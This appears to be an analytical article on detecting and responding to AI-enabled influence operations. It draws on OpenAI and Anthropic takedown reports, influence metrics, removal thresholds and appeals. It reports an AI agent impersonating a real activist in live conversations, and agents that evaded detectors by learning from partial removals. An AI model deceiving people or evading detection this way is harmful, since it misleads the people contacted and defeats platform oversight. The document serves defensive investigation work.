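OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian operation and an Iranian one. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

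The reports described a research centre in Latin America that the operators apparently controlled through an invented woman, Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*) writes that the centre's local employees seem not to have known they were working for Russians, and that much of its published work was apparently their own research. An investigator who looked for fake people or machine-written text would have cleared most of the centre's staff and output.

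The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian operation used seven fake Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles. Seven bylines spread over various outlets would hardly show up in a coordination network. OpenAI also says the operation posted comments en masse, and those comments would be a better target for link analysis.

It is unclear what first drew OpenAI's attention to either set of users. The operators' reports to their superiors are also imperfect evidence, because the operators had a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI therefore looked into the campaigns' impact separately.

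### Nine operations on Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. Two investigations began with outside tips, one from a group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner and one from OpenAI. Anthropic says it found the other seven through its own detection systems or investigations, but does not explain how these work.

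Links were most useful in the case of LKM Company, a French advertising agency that Anthropic connected to about 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts. The agency registered the sites' domains within ten weeks and hosted the sites behind a single deployment. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Clustering by text and timing could have found this group. The network supported whichever side was paying, and although Anthropic identified the company running the accounts, it could not confirm who the company's customers were.

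Links between accounts can fail to reveal a network. In another case, at least four people who worked for media outlets of an exiled Iranian opposition movement used Claude through accounts with no common infrastructure or visible coordination. Anthropic connected them through a shared AI agent platform, whose memory files held the same instructions, but a social media company would have seen only the resulting posts.

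The logs also show what the model did, which differed greatly between cases:

- In Kenya, one person asked for batches of 50 tweets and decided the message beforehand.
- In Bangladesh, a program requested fake headlines and stories in fixed batches.
- In Malaysia, a Turkish company used Claude to build software that managed about 1,000 fake accounts.
- In the Iranian opposition case, an agent imitated a real activist and held live conversations with the activist's contacts.

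Only the last case clearly involves a model handling an account's interactions. In Malaysia the model helped write the software, which doesn't show that it chose what each account did afterwards. "AI-enabled" can describe all four cases, so an investigator should ask what task the model performed.

### What each investigator can see

Platforms, model providers and outside researchers see different parts of the same operation.

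| Investigator | Usually sees | Usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Registration details, devices, login addresses, deleted posts | Activity elsewhere, and who pays or gives the orders |
| Model provider | Prompts, drafts, plans, code and sometimes an employer's name | Much of what happens after posting, and anyone running a downloaded model privately |
| Outside researcher | Public posts on several platforms, websites and company records | Registration and device data, and removed posts that nobody saved |

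In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic traced 29 Claude accounts to one person but could not identify all the channels that published the output. A platform could see the channels but not know that one person was behind them. For the campaigns that the *New York Times* traced to downloadable Chinese models, there may be no provider's log.

In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes how platforms and researchers used to combine their evidence. She writes that the observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. A platform's login data might show that a network operated from China, but it didn't always show who ran the network or whether the government was involved. Outside evidence supported the platform's account in some cases but not in others.

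Much of this cooperation has ended. X stopped offering free access to its programming interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Researchers can therefore collect fewer of the complete repost records they need to map coordination networks. The observatory also closed after political pressure.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two legal routes to data from the largest platforms. One covers data that is already public on the platform. The other lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. Both are limited to research on systemic risks in the EU, so a study of a campaign aimed only at Bolivia might not qualify. A platform can also ask the regulator to amend a request for non-public data that would expose trade secrets or create serious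 security weaknesses. Platforms may well make that argument about the device signals that would be most useful for confirming a network.

Legal rights have not guaranteed researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Ranking groups by influence

Size is a poor guide to which of several suspected groups an investigator should examine first. DiResta cites six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections and produced 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes.

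Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, propose two better measures. The first uses a cascade, a tree that records who reposted a post from whom. A group's influence is the number of ordinary accounts that reposted directly from one of its members. Dividing this by the most that the same number of accounts could have achieved anywhere in the tree gives

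ρ = observed influence / best possible influence

Suppose three accounts repost an ordinary user's post. Six ordinary accounts then repost it from the first, three from the second and one from the third. If the second and third belong to a campaign, their influence is 3 + 1, or 4. Two accounts could have had an influence of at most 6 + 3, or 9, by holding the first and second positions, so ρ is 4/9, or about 0.44.

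The algorithm starts with the accounts that nobody reposted and works back towards the original post, because trying every set of positions would take too long in a large cascade. At each account, it stores the best result for every possible number of campaign accounts in that branch, once with the account itself in the campaign and once without. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the cascade and the square of the number of campaign accounts.

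Di Marco and colleagues applied this to 4,116 cascades from the 2019 British election. In the larger cascades, coordinated accounts often achieved only about 10% of the possible influence. These accounts met a test for coordination, but nobody had established that they were inauthentic.

The second measure needs only a repost network. A simulation starts with the campaign's accounts, and each newly reached account gets one chance, with a probability of 30%, to pass the message to each of its neighbours. The researchers repeated this with the same number of the network's most central accounts, which they found by repeatedly stripping away the least connected ones. They then calculated

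R = accounts reached from the campaign / accounts reached from the central accounts

On takedown data, most Iranian campaigns had an R above 1, so their accounts were better placed than the central ones. Ecuadorian and Cuban campaigns also scored well, while Russian, Chinese and Thai ones generally scored lower. The number of campaign accounts explained little of the difference (correlation 0.14).

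These results measure how far messages could spread, not whether anyone changed their mind. The 30% is an assumption, although other values gave consistent results. The ordinary accounts in the data had also used the campaigns' hashtags, so they were probably more likely than most users to repost the campaigns' messages.

Both measures are ratios, so priorities shouldn't depend on them alone. A group of 20 accounts with an R of 1.2 might reach 300 ordinary users, while a group of 500 with an R of 0.8 might reach 20,000. The second group deserves attention first, unless the smaller one is growing quickly or targets something urgent, such as voting instructions. Labelling errors also matter, because undetected campaign accounts that repost the group's posts would count as ordinary people it had influenced.

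Repost networks also don't show influence that leaves the platform. Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. It put a Kenyan operation in Category One and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four, because a local radio station broadcast the Russian operation's material daily. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI put its Russian case in Category Five. OpenAI also found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did, so an investigator should look for news coverage before dismissing a group with few reposts.

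### Choosing what to do

The right response depends on which findings the evidence supports and how much harm a mistake would do.

| Action | Evidence needed | Cost if the accounts are innocent | What an operator can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Unusual links | Intrusion, especially if staff examine private records | Continue the campaign |
| Label | Proof of whatever the label states | Public suspicion | Reach people who ignore the label |
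| Limit reach | Strong evidence of inauthenticity or rule-breaking | A lost audience, perhaps without an explanation | Reach existing contacts and post elsewhere |
| Remove | The same evidence, checked for each account | Loss of the account, its contacts and its history | Open new accounts |
| Publish | Separate support for each finding announced | Damage to reputations that a correction may not repair | Learn from the disclosure |

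A simple calculation can set the threshold for removal. If p is the probability that an account belongs to the campaign, B the benefit of removing a campaign account and H the harm of removing an ordinary one, removal does more good than harm on average if

p > H / (H + B)

If wrongly removing someone is nine times as bad as leaving a campaign account in place, an account should be removed only when the probability that it belongs to the campaign is above 90%. A flag from a detector whose flags are right half the time is therefore a reason to investigate an account but not to remove it. The threshold for watching an account can be lower because watching does less harm.

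A platform can remove an account for breaking a rule without knowing who runs it, as Google has done with spam clusters on YouTube. Publicly accusing a government of running the accounts requires much more evidence. Labels should also match the evidence. An analyst may be able to prove that accounts posted the same links within seconds of each other, but not that they are "Chinese bots".

Errors in reporting a network can harm people who never had an account in it. DiResta complains that politicians inflated X's 200 relevant accounts to 200,000 Chinese accounts manufacturing opposition to data centres. TNW cites a survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, so most of the opposition was real. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, noted that every report he had seen on this Chinese propaganda came from a technology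 company with an interest in building data centres. A publisher can reduce these problems by giving figures for the network's reach and letting independent researchers examine the data.

### Appeals

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain removals and most reductions in reach to the user concerned. The explanation is particularly important when a platform limits someone's reach, because the person might otherwise never notice. All but the smallest online platforms must also let users complain for free for at least six months, and may not rely on software alone to decide the complaints.

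The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 accounts, 200 of them wrongly. If a quarter of those 200 people appeal and all succeed, the platform reverses 50 decisions. It might conclude that its error rate was 5% when it was 20%. Reviewing a random sample of all removals, appealed or not, would give a better estimate.

A successful appeal should also prompt a review of the rest of the group, because its members may have the same innocent explanation. If the cleared account was a seed for joint labelling, the platform should correct its label and recalculate its neighbours' scores. Reviewers shouldn't rely on how convincing an appeal sounds, since an operator can have a language model write a convincing one for every account.

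### What removal does to later evidence

Removing a network's accounts also removes them from the data investigators will use to find the next network. Linvill could examine X's claim only because Clemson had kept copies of posts from suspended accounts. Before removing a group, a platform should save the group's links, timestamps and registration records, along with the reason for each label. Otherwise, later investigators may be unable to tell whether a new group resembles the old one or whether the old labels were right.

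Operators may also return on another platform. Stanford researchers found dozens of accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them as part of influence networks, including 81 linked to China. Anthropic found its Kenyan case through a tip from OpenAI about users who had returned after a ban. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that Anthropic's published report helped it connect an operation on Anthropic's models to one OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier.

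The timing of removals affects what an operator learns. Removing accounts a few at a time lets the operator compare the removed accounts with the survivors, feedback of the kind that helped Tian and Rizoiu's agents evade detectors. Removing the whole network at once reveals less, but the campaign continues while investigators map it. If a group is spreading false voting instructions the day before an election, waiting for a complete map would be a mistake. If a campaign is slow and has almost no audience, watching it for a few more weeks may do little harm and may expose accounts that would otherwise survive.
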